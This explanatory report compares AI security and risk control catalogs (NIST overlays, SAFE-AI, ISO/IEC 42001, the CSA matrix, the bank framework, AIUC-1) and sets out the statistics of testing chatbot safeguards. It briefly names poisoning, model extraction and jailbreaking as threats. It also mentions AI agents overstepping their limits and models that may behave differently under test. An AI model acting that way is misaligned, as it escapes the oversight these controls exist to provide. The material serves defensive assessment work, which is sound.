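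| | RA-05, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning | SC-07(10), Prevent Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|
| In the moderate baseline | Yes | No, so the overlay adds it |
| When it applies | Continuously | Deployment and maintenance |
| Requirement | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Blank for frequency | Scan at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals the organization sets | Left open |
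| New discussion | Extend scans to machine-learning libraries, model files and other AI components | Stop leaks of information that attackers could use to extract private data or study the model, and test for such leaks |

With NIST's suggested values for RA-05, an assessor can look up when the team last retrained the model and ask for the scan that followed. She would still have to decide which changes were significant, and the organization still chooses how often to scan in between.

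SC-07(10) covers exfiltration, or getting information out of a system without permission. In an ordinary network, an attacker might copy files to an outside server. An attacker can also get information out of an AI system by asking it questions, and NIST suggests testing whether someone could feed a model data that makes it reveal more of its training data later. Each organization sets its own testing frequency, and NIST says only that this may depend on how sensitive the data is and how critical the system is. An assessor couldn't fault an organization for testing every five years if that was the interval it had set.

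NIST didn't change the requirement in any of the 11 entries. It suggested a value for only one, RA-05, and tailored the other ten only by adding discussion, which imposes no requirements. An assessor would therefore check almost the same conditions as before, but with a better idea of where to look. For instance, the new discussion of AC-06 extends least privilege to training pipelines and AI agents. An assessor who would otherwise have checked only employees' accounts might notice that the training pipeline can read every file in the company.

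NIST may go further in the full overlay. The overlay template allows changes to the requirements, and NIST asked reviewers whether SP 800-53 needs new controls for AI. Even so, NIST doesn't require anyone to use the overlays.

### What NIST has published

NIST plans to publish the overlays as a series of reports, starting with IR 8605 on the method and IR 8605A on predictive AI. It first aimed to release a public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In the January outline, it moved the first two drafts to the quarter ending in June 2026. In May, Victoria Pillitteri, who manages the responsible NIST group, expected the overlay on predictive AI in the summer and the one on agents by early fall, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). As of NIST's 20 October update, the project page listed nothing newer than the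 outline.

| Document | Latest public target for a draft | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overlay concept paper | – | Published August 2025 |
| Outline for predictive AI | – | Published January 2026 |
| IR 8605, overview and method | June 2026 | No draft listed |
| IR 8605A, predictive AI | Summer 2026 | No draft listed |
| IR 8605B, generative AI | 2026 or 2027 | No draft listed |
| IR 8605C, AI developers | 2026 or 2027 | No draft listed |
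| IR 8605D, AI agents | Early fall 2026 | No draft listed |
| IR 8596, Cyber AI Profile, preliminary draft | – | Published December 2025 |
| IR 8596, initial public draft | Summer 2026 | NIST still reviewing comments in November |

NIST hopes to finish the whole series in 2027 if it has the resources. It finished the 2025 controls on software patches much faster, but patching was a familiar subject. For AI, it has to work out which attacks matter before it can choose the controls.

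### SAFE-AI: starting from the attacks

MITRE, the nonprofit behind the ATT&CK list of attackers' techniques, published its own method before the overlay project began. In *SAFE-AI*, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) start from ATLAS, MITRE's equivalent list for attacks on AI. They divide an AI system into four elements: its environment (such as networks and storage), the software platform, the model and the data. For each threat, they choose SP 800-53 controls for the relevant elements and describe the risk that remains after the controls are in place.

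| Threat | Environment | Platform | Model | Data | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of models | AC-03, AC-06, CM-07, SC-37 | AC-03, AC-05, AC-06, AU-02, CM-05 | AC-03, AC-05, AC-06, AU-02, AU-03, CM-05, CM-07, SC-24, SI-20 | AC-06 | Insiders, and corruption that nobody notices |
| Data poisoning | SC-07, SC-08 | None | SC-08 | AC-14, CM-07, SC-08, SI-04, SI-10 | The trusted data used for comparison may itself be incomplete or unrepresentative |
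| Model poisoning | None | None | SR-03 | None | Insiders, and attacks that testing misses |

They identify 100 controls that AI may affect and supply interview questions that assessors can add to their usual plans without learning a new process.

They also extend an old security rule to AI models, advising that a model changed by exposure to sensitive information be treated as sensitive itself, because someone may be able to extract the information by asking the right questions. A hospital that fine-tuned a chatbot on patients' records would have to guard the chatbot's weights as carefully as the records.

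The residual risk column is a useful addition, and NIST's template for the overlays has no equivalent. MEASURE 2.6 in the AI RMF requires the remaining risk to be within the organization's tolerance, which the organization can't judge if it assumes the controls removed all of the risk. But the column describes the risk only in words, so a company can't learn from it whether one poisoning attempt in ten would succeed or one in a thousand.

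The MITRE and NIST teams also chose very different controls for the same threat. Pillitteri and Vassilev listed 11 controls for model poisoning and indicated that there were more. Kressel and colleagues listed only SR-03, on supply chain controls, which is also one of the 11. Part of the difference comes from how the teams divided the subject, since SAFE-AI has separate entries for poisoned data and insiders and refers readers to the latter. NIST also labeled its list notional. Still, an organization that read only the model poisoning row in each document would get two very different plans.

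### Connecting the catalog to guidance for developers

According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, the agency plans to map SP 800-53 to two of its other documents in the overlay for AI developers. Both cover what NIST calls dual-use foundation models, powerful general-purpose models that people could use for serious harm as well as ordinary work.

SP 800-218A extends NIST's guidance on secure software development to these models and to generative AI. It identifies the security-critical parts of a model and good practices for securing them. SP 800-53 controls should map well to these practices. For example, a practice for protecting model weights would link to AC-03 on enforcing access rights and SC-28 on protecting stored information. A developer that had already implemented both controls could see how much of the practice it had covered.

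Draft NIST AI 800-1, which covers managing the risk of model misuse, will probably be harder to map. Security controls can help prevent theft of the weights, which matters because a thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards. But access controls would admit a paying customer who logs in with his own password and asks for help with a weapon. SP 800-53 has no control written to assess how much the model's answer would help him.

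NIST describes the mapping as "resources pending" and hasn't said whether it will specify the type of each relationship or provide only a crosswalk.

### The Cyber AI Profile

The overlays adapt controls, while the Cyber AI Profile adapts outcomes. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, go through all 106 subcategories of CSF 2.0 and consider each from three angles, which they call focus areas:

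- Secure covers protecting an organization's own AI systems.
- Defend covers using AI to protect the organization, for instance by sorting through security alerts.
- Thwart covers resisting attackers who use AI, for instance to write convincing fraudulent emails.

Each subcategory has a proposed priority in each focus area: 1 for high, 2 for moderate and 3 for "foundational". The table shows three entries on assets.

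| Subcategory | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID.AM-01, hardware inventories | 3: standard cybersecurity practices apply | 2: list the specialized computers that run AI defenses | 3: standard practices apply |
| ID.AM-02, inventories of software, services and systems | 2: standard practices apply, though embedded AI can be hard to identify | 2: include models, agents, keys and data | 3: standard practices apply |
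| ID.AM-03, maps of network data flows | 1: separate traffic from people, ordinary programs, AI tools and outside sources | 2: map the data flows of AI systems | 2: standard practices apply |

ID.AM-02 could have made GOVERN 1.6, the AI RMF's outcome on AI inventories, more specific. But the advice to list models and agents is in the Defend column, which covers AI that protects the organization. For the organization's other AI systems, the guidance under Secure is only that standard practices apply and that embedded AI can be hard to find.

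The informative references are uneven. Megas and colleagues copied the SP 800-53 controls for each subcategory from NIST's existing crosswalk with the CSF, so ID.AM-01 maps to CM-08 and PM-05, just as it does without AI. Nobody has reconsidered whether AI calls for different controls. They also looked for AI references, but several entries in the Thwart column are marked only "pending additional inputs".

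Some of the AI references are only very loosely related to the subcategories they appear under. GV.OC-01 is about understanding the organization's mission, but its Secure column cites a supply-chain entry from a list of language model risks by OWASP, a software security nonprofit. The entry has little to do with the organization's mission, and it reappears under many other subcategories. The AI RMF is missing, though Megas and colleagues planned to add it in a later version because NIST was revising it.

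### 1,400 comments

NIST discussed the draft at a workshop in January 2026 and received more than 1,400 comments. According to NIST, participants wanted help with implementation, especially for smaller organizations, but not guidelines so specific that they would soon go out of date. They described testing AI systems as a common challenge and asked for a machine-readable version and more examples involving AI agents. NIST published the full summary, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues' *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (2026), in August.

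Many commenters found the priorities unclear. The draft called them subjective and warned that "foundational" did not mean low priority. In its *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for an April working session, NIST set out four options for the priorities and preferred to drop them. It argued that priorities differ between organizations such as hospitals and shops, could conflict with those in other profiles, and would quickly become outdated.

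These are fair points, but the priorities were the closest thing the Profile had to a selection rule. Without them, an organization with money for ten improvements would have to choose from 106 subcategories by reading the considerations. NIST's SP 800-53 baselines also serve varied users, yet they provide a starting point.

Another option was a scale showing how far AI changes ordinary practice. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), the slides for the April session, illustrated it with PR.AA-01, on managing identities and credentials. The slides list the change as "minimal" under Secure, which had specific advice about AI accounts, and "substantial" under Thwart, where standard practices applied. These ratings look reversed, since AI-specific advice suggests a larger change than standard practices do, but they may have been placeholders.

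Commenters also objected to the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply". NIST argued that AI often makes no material difference, and that encrypting model weights, for example, is no different from encrypting other stored data. Commenters replied that language models bring risks that standard controls don't fully cover, such as weight extraction and attacks through prompts. Both positions can be right, because encryption protects the weights from a thief who copies the disk but doesn't stop someone from learning about the model by sending it thousands of questions.

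One suggestion was to agree on minimum standards for specific things, such as AI agents' privileges and recovery tests. NIST instead preferred a new phrase, "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified", defined to mean that the existing cybersecurity program is sufficient for AI systems "within the context of acceptable risk". That is a strong conclusion to draw from an unfinished literature review.

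### Where security stops

NIST intends the overlays to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, which means keeping information secret, unaltered and accessible to those who need it. In GovCIO Media's *NIST to Release New AI Cybersecurity Guidance as Federal Use Expands*, Martin Stanley of NIST described the work as identifying risks that cybersecurity can help with, such as someone fooling or stealing a model. Megas and colleagues limit the Profile to cybersecurity, and Kressel and colleagues exclude fairness, explainability and reliability from SAFE-AI.

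NIST's own example of a résumé screener shows where this leaves an employer. The problems in the table are invented.

| What goes wrong | Does the planned overlay address it? |
|---|---|
| A competitor steals the model | Yes, as a loss of confidentiality |
| Someone slips false hiring records into the training data | Yes, as a loss of integrity |
| An attacker floods the system with requests until it stops working | Yes, as a loss of availability |
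| An update makes the model mark down older applicants | Partly, through CM-04 |
| The model learned from the company's past hiring to mark down women | No |

CM-04 requires an organization to analyze the impact of changes to a system. In the outline, NIST extends this analysis to the model's behavior and warns that even a small change could introduce bias. But if the first version was already biased, there may be no change to analyze. Under SA-15(01), NIST expects organizations to hold back models that miss the quality metrics those organizations set, so the employer could also set a fairness threshold there. NIST's discussion of that control suggests metrics for resilience against known attacks and doesn't mention fairness.

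The line between security and safety is harder to draw when someone deliberately provokes a harmful answer. ATLAS lists jailbreaking, or getting around a language model's restrictions, as an attack technique. A security team can therefore treat it as an attack if a user tricks Birch's medicine chatbot into explaining how to poison someone. There is no attack if the chatbot tells an honest patient to take twice the safe dose, though this may harm the patient more than the theft of the model's weights would.

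Federal guidance on incidents reflects the same distinction. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, cites CSF outcomes throughout but covers incidents in which an AI agent oversteps its limits without an attacker directing it. An AI incident therefore need not be a cybersecurity incident. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), likewise includes harm from misuse and malfunction, as well as cyberattacks, among AI incidents.

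SP 800-53 could still be useful for safety. The outline's 48 further candidates include SI-17, on fail-safe procedures, which requires an organization to list possible failures and what the system should do about each. Birch could list "a question beyond the chatbot's knowledge" as a failure and "refer the patient to a pharmacist" as the response. An assessor could then ask the chatbot obscure questions and see how it responded. The control would give MEASURE 2.6 a testable condition for failing safely, but it would protect patients only if the chatbot could recognize the questions it was likely to get wrong.

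## Catalogs written for AI: ISO/IEC 42001, the CSA matrix and bank control objectives

NIST's planned overlays cover only security, so they would not help an employer whose résumé-screening model had learned to score women lower. Other organizations have published AI catalogs with a wider scope. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, lists controls in its Annex A. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a nonprofit that writes security guidance for cloud services, publishes the AI Controls Matrix. In February 2026, the US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework (FS AI RMF), the work of the Cyber Risk Institute, a coalition of financial institutions and trade associations.

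| | ISO/IEC 42001, Annex A | CSA AI Controls Matrix | FS AI RMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 38 controls in 9 groups | 243 controls in 18 domains | 230 control objectives in 4 functions |
| Basis for choosing | The organization's own risk assessment | The organization's role, such as developer or customer | How far the organization has adopted AI |
| Usual check | Audit by an outside certifier | Questionnaire in a public registry | Self-assessment, with sample evidence |

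### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificate

ISO and its sister body IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Its main clauses describe a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organization uses to run its AI work. The largest group of controls in Annex A has nine controls and covers the life cycle of an AI system. Other groups cover data, effects on people, and dealings with suppliers and customers.

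An organization selects controls much as it would under ISO/IEC 27001, and the consultancy RiskProfs notes that it must justify each exclusion in a statement of applicability. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, auditors rely mainly on that statement to decide what to examine. The alliance's article gives A.8.4 as the control on human oversight, but A.8.4 is about informing users of incidents, so control numbers in secondary guides are worth checking against the standard itself.

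Microsoft's crosswalk links MEASURE 2.6, the AI RMF's outcome on safety, to four ISO entries, including A.6.2.4. That control requires an organization to define and document how it verifies and validates an AI system and to specify criteria for using those methods. Alder, the invented company that asked its medicine chatbot 200 questions, could meet it by writing "200 questions a year, no dangerous answers", and Birch could meet it by writing "3,000 questions whenever the model changes". SP 800-53 also has blanks for the organization to fill in, but those in CM-08 cover a frequency and a list of details, while A.6.2.4 leaves the whole test to the organization.

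A.5.4 would be more useful to the employer with the résumé screener. It requires an organization to assess and document how an AI system could affect individuals and groups throughout the system's life cycle. An auditor could object if the employer had never considered how the screener treats women. But the standard doesn't specify what gap between men's and women's scores is too large, so the employer would have to decide that.

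A certifier audits the organization in two stages. The first is mostly a document review. In the second, which usually takes one to three weeks, auditors interview staff, watch processes at work and collect evidence on the Annex A controls, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. The organization has to correct any failures before it receives the certificate, which lasts three years. Surveillance audits follow every year. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* puts their length at a third of the initial review's, often two to five days.

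The initial audit covers every Annex A control in the organization's scope, but surveillance auditors often check only a sample of them. If Alder cut its test from 200 questions to 20 after its first audit, an auditor who sampled other controls might not notice before the certificate came up for renewal.

Certifiers had no AI-specific rules until July 2025, when ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, the requirements for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42001 had by then been out for nineteen months. *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, describes "a new certification market" and gives that as the reason for specifying what auditors need to know. A customer looking at an early certificate may want to ask who issued it and whether the certifier has since adopted the newer requirements.

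A certificate shows that an outside auditor found a working process for managing AI, not that any system is safe. The auditor can issue it without asking the chatbot any questions. The process still has some value, because a company that has to record and correct its failures is more likely to discover that 200 questions were too few. But Alder and Birch could both hold the certificate even if one had fifteen times as much evidence as the other.

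### The CSA matrix

CSA built the AI Controls Matrix on its older Cloud Controls Matrix and carried over many of the entries. The matrix labels each control with the parties responsible for it, such as the cloud provider, the model's developer, the company that builds an application on the model, and the customer. The labels don't reflect how much harm a failure could do, so a company whose chatbot recommends films would start from the same controls as one whose chatbot advises on blood thinners.

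CSA's control A&A-02 requires an organization to have independent audit and assurance assessments at least once a year, in line with relevant standards. Since CSA sets the interval, an assessor can fault a company whose last audit was eighteen months ago. The audit's content is harder to fault, because CSA leaves it to the "relevant standards", which for AI are mostly the documents discussed here.

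A provider can answer a questionnaire based on the matrix and post the answers in STAR, CSA's public registry. CSA also publishes guidelines for auditors, but a self-completed questionnaire doesn't need an auditor. Customers can use the posted answers to compare providers with little effort, provided the answers are honest.

Much of the matrix covers ordinary security. Of its 243 controls, 21 cover encryption and key management, and 15 cover the physical security of data centers. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*, which compares the matrix with SP 800-53 control by control, estimates that SP 800-53 covers 74.4% of the average control. It rates the coverage as full for 37 controls, substantial for 161, partial for 43 and weak for two.

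That percentage isn't very reliable, because several of the explanations behind it are wrong. One describes PM-05 as covering the security workforce, but PM-05 is the inventory of an organization's systems. AIS-12 is about managing source code, but its explanation is about monitoring a running model. AIS-13 is about sandboxing (confining a program so that it can't affect anything outside), but its explanation is about hiring people to attack the system. The titles are enough to confirm that a bank or hospital already using SP 800-53 has done some of the work the matrix requires, but not how much.

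The matrix is worth reading because its 243 entries also include some that an ordinary security team might not think of, such as AIS-11 on security boundaries for AI agents.

### 230 objectives for banks

U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* presents the FS AI RMF as an adaptation of NIST's AI RMF to financial services. The Cyber Risk Institute kept NIST's functions, categories and subcategories and added a fourth level beneath them. Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) counts 230 "controls" at this level. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), by contributors to the framework, confirms the number but calls them control objectives. "Control objectives" is the better term because the entries state what a control must achieve and leave the method open.

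NIST's GOVERN 1.1 outcome is that an organization understands, manages and documents the legal requirements for its AI. To meet GV-1.1.1, the first objective under that outcome, a bank identifies the laws, regulations, contracts and sector rules that apply to it, tracks them, and builds them into the policies, procedures and operations that govern its AI. It also updates its governance documents, brings its daily practice into line, and verifies that it still complies as the rules change.

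An auditor could ask for the list of rules and compare it with the bank's policies. If a new state law took effect in January and the policies still omitted it in June, that would be a finding. She couldn't fault the bank for reviewing its list only once a year, because GV-1.1.1 sets no interval and has no blank where one could be filled in.

The Cyber Risk Institute put example controls and evidence in a reference guide, one level below the objectives. For each objective, the guide gives five illustrative controls and four examples of evidence, for a total of 1,150 controls and 920 examples of evidence. By that count, it has more controls than SP 800-53 has entries. But a bank doesn't have to adopt any of the guide's controls or explain why it left them out.

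Opinions differ on how much the guide would help a bank under examination. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler calls the framework a "remediation blueprint" and says many of its entries specify system behaviors, owners and evidence "expected to withstand audit and supervisory review". KPMG is more cautious, even though it helped write the framework and has a commercial interest in promoting it, since it sells help with adoption. It warns that the examples don't guarantee that a bank will satisfy regulators or auditors, and that the framework doesn't cover every AI risk or control.

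To choose among the objectives, a bank fills in a questionnaire on six subjects, including the business impact of its AI, its use of other companies' AI and the sensitivity of its data. The answers place it in one of four stages: Initial, Minimal, Evolving or Embedded. A bank in the Initial stage has 21 objectives, and one in the Embedded stage has all 230.

This is a real selection rule, and it leaves a small credit union with much less to read. But it assigns one stage to the whole organization. Suppose a bank uses AI only for drafting internal memos and for one agent that can send payments. The bank may postpone objectives the agent needs now if it classifies itself as a light user of AI, but if the agent puts it in a late stage, the memo tool comes under objectives it hardly needs. NIST avoids this problem in SP 800-53B because agencies rate each system separately.

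### What a bank examiner does with illustrative controls

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, looks at each use of AI separately. On 4 November 2026 it issued *Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework*, a guide for its examiners. The guide notes that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. Banks may classify a use of AI by the harm a failure could do, how much authority they have given the AI and how closely people oversee it.

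The guide has sixteen components, from privacy to internal audit. For the first, on purpose, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists what a bank may document before it deploys an AI system and after any material change:

- what the system is and isn't for
- who or what may call on it
- which data and systems it may access
- which actions it could take
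- when a person must review its work or suspend it

The bank may also link these limits to an owner in its AI inventory. An examiner could check such a record without measuring anything about the model. If the bank in the example above had limited its agent to payments of $1,000, she could see whether the agent's account in the payment system had the same limit.

The OCC deliberately used words like "may" and "could" throughout the guide. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the guide sets no new expectations or enforceable standards, and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. A bank with no record of its agent's limits would not have broken any rule in the guide. But its managers now know what an examiner might ask about, and most will want to have an answer ready.

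Illustrative controls are more useful here than in NIST's Playbook because an examiner with authority reads the bank's answers. The examiner can question staff, decide that a control is too weak for a payment agent, and come back the following year. A hospital that buys a chatbot from Alder has no such power, so it needs a control specific enough to use without an examiner's judgment.

In April 2026, the OCC and two other regulators updated their guidance on model risk management (OCC, 2026), one of the practices NIST suggests in the Playbook. The guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI, and the OCC intends its new framework mainly to fill that gap. The OCC now considers that some principles of model risk management may be instructive for chatbots and agents, and it expects to revise its guide regularly as the technology changes.

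### AIUC-1: testing the agent

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents that adds a test of how the system behaves, which an ISO/IEC 42001 audit can omit. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies and insures AI agents, launched it in 2025. It has more than 50 controls under six principles: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact.

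Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation for AIUC-1, says an auditor must review an agent's production code, configuration and logs. The agent is then tested with thousands of prompts written to make it misbehave before it can receive a certificate. According to Schellman, another AIUC-1 auditor, AIUC does the technical testing and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects the audit evidence. AIUC repeats the tests at least every quarter.

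Repeated testing matters because a vendor may change an agent's underlying model several times a year. A harmful change could go unnoticed for almost twelve months with a yearly audit, or about three with quarterly tests. Birch's policy of retesting whenever the model changes would catch it sooner, but would miss harm from other causes, such as a new type of attack. A careful customer would therefore ask for both regularly scheduled tests and a retest after each model change.

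AIUC also updates the standard itself every quarter. This keeps the tests close to current attacks, but an agent certified in March may have met different requirements from one certified in November. NIST, by contrast, lets users of SP 800-53 put off some changes for years so that they can keep up.

*Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026) reports that Fieldguide, which sells AI agents to accountants, now holds three kinds of assurance.

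| Document | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company's process for managing AI | Whether a given agent behaves well |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Whether the company's controls on security and related matters worked over a period | Whether the agent gives harmful answers |
| AIUC-1 certificate | The agent's safeguards and its behavior in tests | How it behaves in situations outside the tests |

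The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, has joined AIUC in offering the last two together. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a promising step but warns that better methods can't guarantee credible results. An evaluator might agree to a narrow scope and issue a favorable report that customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. She also thinks evaluators' objectivity deserves scrutiny if they helped design the controls under review. Desai's company sells these audits and would benefit from stricter rules on who may conduct them, but her warnings apply equally to its own products.

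They apply to AIUC in particular, since it publishes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Selling insurance may make AIUC stricter, because it could have to pay for damage caused by a dangerous agent it certified. But the fees give it a reason to be lenient, because it will lose customers if it fails too many of them. Which incentive is stronger probably depends on how many certified agents AIUC also insures and how much of each loss it would bear.

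Passing the tests is better evidence of safety than an ISO certificate, but it covers just the prompts that were tested. Birch's clean result was informative only if the test questions resembled what patients ask, and adversarial prompts are designed not to. An agent could resist every attempt to trick it and still give the wrong dose to a patient who asks in good faith.

Customers can also misunderstand what the certificate covers. CSA lets companies in its STAR registry add an AIUC-1 mark to their listing. The mark is based on tests of an agent, so a customer buying a different product from the same company should check which agent AIUC tested.

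### Reading a mapping row by row

An organization can use a mapping to get from the AI RMF to controls. One of the most detailed is the Secure Controls Framework (SCF) set theory relationship mapping, which links the AI RMF to SCF's own catalog. All the rows below have a functional rationale.

| AI RMF entry | SCF control | Relationship | Strength (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 1, policies and practices for AI risk | AAT-01, AI governance | Subset of | 10 |
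| GOVERN 1.2, trustworthy AI in policies and practices | SEA-01, secure engineering principles | Subset of | 10 |
| GOVERN 1.2, trustworthy AI in policies and practices | AAT-01.2, trustworthy AI | Intersects with | 5 |
| GOVERN 1.6, inventory of AI systems | AAT-02, inventory of AI | Intersects with | 5 |
| GOVERN 1.6, inventory of AI systems | AST-02, asset inventories | Intersects with | 5 |
| GOVERN 1.6, inventory of AI systems | DCH-02, data and asset classification | Intersects with | 5 |

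The first row is accurate but not very useful, because it gives an assessor nothing more to check. GOVERN 1 is the outcome that policies, processes, procedures and practices for AI risk are "in place, transparent, and implemented effectively". AAT-01 repeats this almost word for word after the phrase "Mechanisms exist to ensure", which is why the row scores 10.

The scores in the two rows for GOVERN 1.2 look reversed. According to the mapping, SEA-01 covers everything in GOVERN 1.2. But SEA-01 is about using recognized security, compliance and resilience practices to design and build technology, and it doesn't mention fairness or explainability, which are both among NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI. AAT-01.2 mentions both and gets half the score. A company that used the scores to set priorities would start with secure engineering and might conclude that it had dealt with fairness.

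For the AI inventory control, AAT-02, "intersects with" is a defensible choice. Only GOVERN 1.6 includes giving the inventory enough resources, and only AAT-02 mentions AI from third parties. The scores don't show which control is most testable, because SCF gives a 5 to the AI inventory, the general asset inventory (AST-02) and the classification of data. A reader has to open all three to find out that it is AST-02, which requires an inventory that is accurate, detailed enough for tracking and available for audit, much like CM-08. AAT-02 requires only that mechanisms exist to develop and maintain an inventory.

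The rows show that someone at SCF compared the two texts and found them related. This saves time for a company that already uses SCF's catalog, because it can see which of its existing controls to reread. As with any mapping, no row shows that a control is enough to achieve the outcome or that it reduces harm.

The mapping will also need updating soon. SCF rates GOVERN 3, on workforce diversity, as "equal" to its control AAT-06, the strongest type of link in the mapping, with a strength of 10. GOVERN 3 is one of the entries that NIST may delete in its revision, which would leave AAT-06 mapped to a text that no longer exists.

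### Where the catalogs agree, and where they are thin

*The Unified Control Framework* (2025), by Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman of the AI governance company Credo AI, proposes 42 controls to reduce duplication between frameworks. Each control addresses several risks and legal requirements, and the paper tests the approach by mapping the controls to Colorado's AI law. The existing documents probably have a lot in common if so few controls can serve so many purposes. The mapping can show that the controls cover the law's requirements, but not that they prevent the harm the law is about.

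Suppliers are one subject the catalogs have in common. ISO/IEC 42001 has a group of controls on suppliers and customers, and the OCC has a component on vendors. In the FS AI RMF, Govern 6.1.1 covers how a bank evaluates and selects other companies' AI, including security, privacy and contracts, and Manage 3.1.5 covers whether it monitors those contracts afterward. Companies have been managing suppliers for a long time, so there were familiar practices to adapt.

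*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri et al., 2025), by a team associated with MIT's AI Risk Repository, sorted 831 mitigations from 13 documents into four categories and 23 subcategories. It found that the documents use terms such as "red teaming" and "risk management" for different actions by different people. A crosswalk could therefore link two entries on red teaming even if one calls for an afternoon of testing by staff and the other for a month of testing by outside specialists.

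The catalogs are thinnest on measurement. The FS AI RMF makes this easy to see because its objectives sit directly under NIST's subcategories.

| Function | NIST subcategories | Control objectives | Objectives per subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 19 | 81 | 4.3 |
| Map | 18 | 47 | 2.6 |
| Measure | 22 | 59 | 2.7 |
| Manage | 13 | 43 | 3.3 |
| All four | 72 | 230 | 3.2 |

Measure has the most subcategories, yet the banks' framework adds far more control objectives to Govern. The number of objectives is only a rough guide, since one good test is worth more than several policies. But the available examples from Measure aren't tests with a pass mark. Under Measure 2.10.1, an organization initially examines the privacy risks of its AI systems, documents the results, and sets up ways to manage risks and incidents such as data breaches. A bank could meet this objective whether or not it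 found serious risks.

### Plural and unproven

AI now has several control catalogs, but none is proven. Cybersecurity also has at least three, so the number alone isn't a problem. But a customer can compare those three on a subject like the hardware inventory, because each has a control for it, and the Cybersecurity Framework gives them a common set of outcomes with maintained links.

For AI, the comparison is harder. Suppose a hospital has offers from three companies. One has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, another has posted a completed CSA questionnaire, and the last has an AIUC-1 certificate. The hospital can't rank them by safety, because it would be comparing an audited process, a set of unaudited answers and a series of tests on one agent. A large supplier can solve the problem by getting all three, but a small one may not be able to afford them.

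Most of SP 800-53 is unproven too, so calling the AI catalogs unproven is a weaker criticism than it sounds. The AI catalogs are younger, and their users have had less time to discover which controls fail. Researchers were eventually able to compare security controls using insurance claims, and AIUC is well placed to do the same for AI controls. It has quarterly test results for each agent it certifies, and it will also learn which of the agents it insures caused losses. If it published the comparison, including results unfavorable to its own standard, buyers would have evidence that no other AI catalog offers.

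The claim that the catalog is no longer missing holds for only some outcomes. An organization that wants a testable control for its AI inventory can use AST-02 today, and a bank can find a reasonable one for its suppliers. For MEASURE 2.6, an organization that followed Microsoft's link to A.6.2.4 would have to supply the test and the criteria itself. Alder's engineer would still have 200 questions and no way to tell from the catalog whether they were the right ones.

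## Testing whether an AI safeguard works

An AI safeguard is a measure meant to keep an AI system from causing harm, such as training, filtering or a limit on access. Suppose Birch, the company whose pharmacists wrote 3,000 test questions, uses all three on its medicine chatbot. Birch trained the model to refer patients to a pharmacist when it doesn't have the answer. A filter blocks answers that recommend too high a dose, and the chatbot has no access to the system that issues prescriptions.

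An assessor could check the limit on access much as she would check a hardware inventory under CM-08. She could look up the permissions of the chatbot's account and then try to open a prescription with it. The filter is harder to check, because a dose can be safe for one patient and dangerous for another. The training is the hardest to check, because she wants to know how the model will answer questions that nobody has asked it yet.

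### What an assessment procedure would need

| What the assessor needs | Hardware inventory | Chatbot's training |
|---|---|---|
| A defined property | The list has every machine, once | The chatbot rarely gives dangerous answers, for some definition of "dangerous" |
| A valid test | Compare the list with the machines | Ask questions like the ones patients ask, and have someone competent grade the answers |
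| A threshold | No missing machines | A maximum rate of dangerous answers, which someone has to choose |
| A reason to expect the same result in use | The machines she checks are the ones in use | Patients may ask other questions, and the model may behave differently in a test |
| A reason to expect the same result after an update | A new scan takes minutes | Any answer could change, so Birch has to test again |

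Birch's pharmacists have to agree on what makes an answer dangerous before they can count the dangerous answers. If the chatbot tells a patient with chest pain to call his doctor in the morning, the advice could kill him even though it contains no false statement about any medicine.

The graders can also miss dangerous answers. A clean test of *n* questions rules out rates above roughly 3/*n* only if the graders catch every dangerous answer. If they catch a share *s* of them, the limit rises to 3/(*sn*). With 3,000 questions and graders who catch three-quarters of the dangerous answers, the limit is about 1.3 in 1,000, so Birch can no longer show that it meets its tolerance of one in 1,000. It could estimate *s* by mixing known dangerous answers into the set being graded.

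Even perfect grading can't reveal dangerous answers to questions that the test leaves out. Suppose 2% of patients' questions are about combining a medicine with a herbal remedy, and the pharmacists didn't think to include any. If the chatbot gives dangerous answers to a tenth of those questions, its overall rate of dangerous answers is at least 0.02 × 0.1, or two in 1,000, which is twice Birch's tolerance.

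### What 445 benchmarks measured

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the construct validity of 445 language model benchmarks, each a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method.

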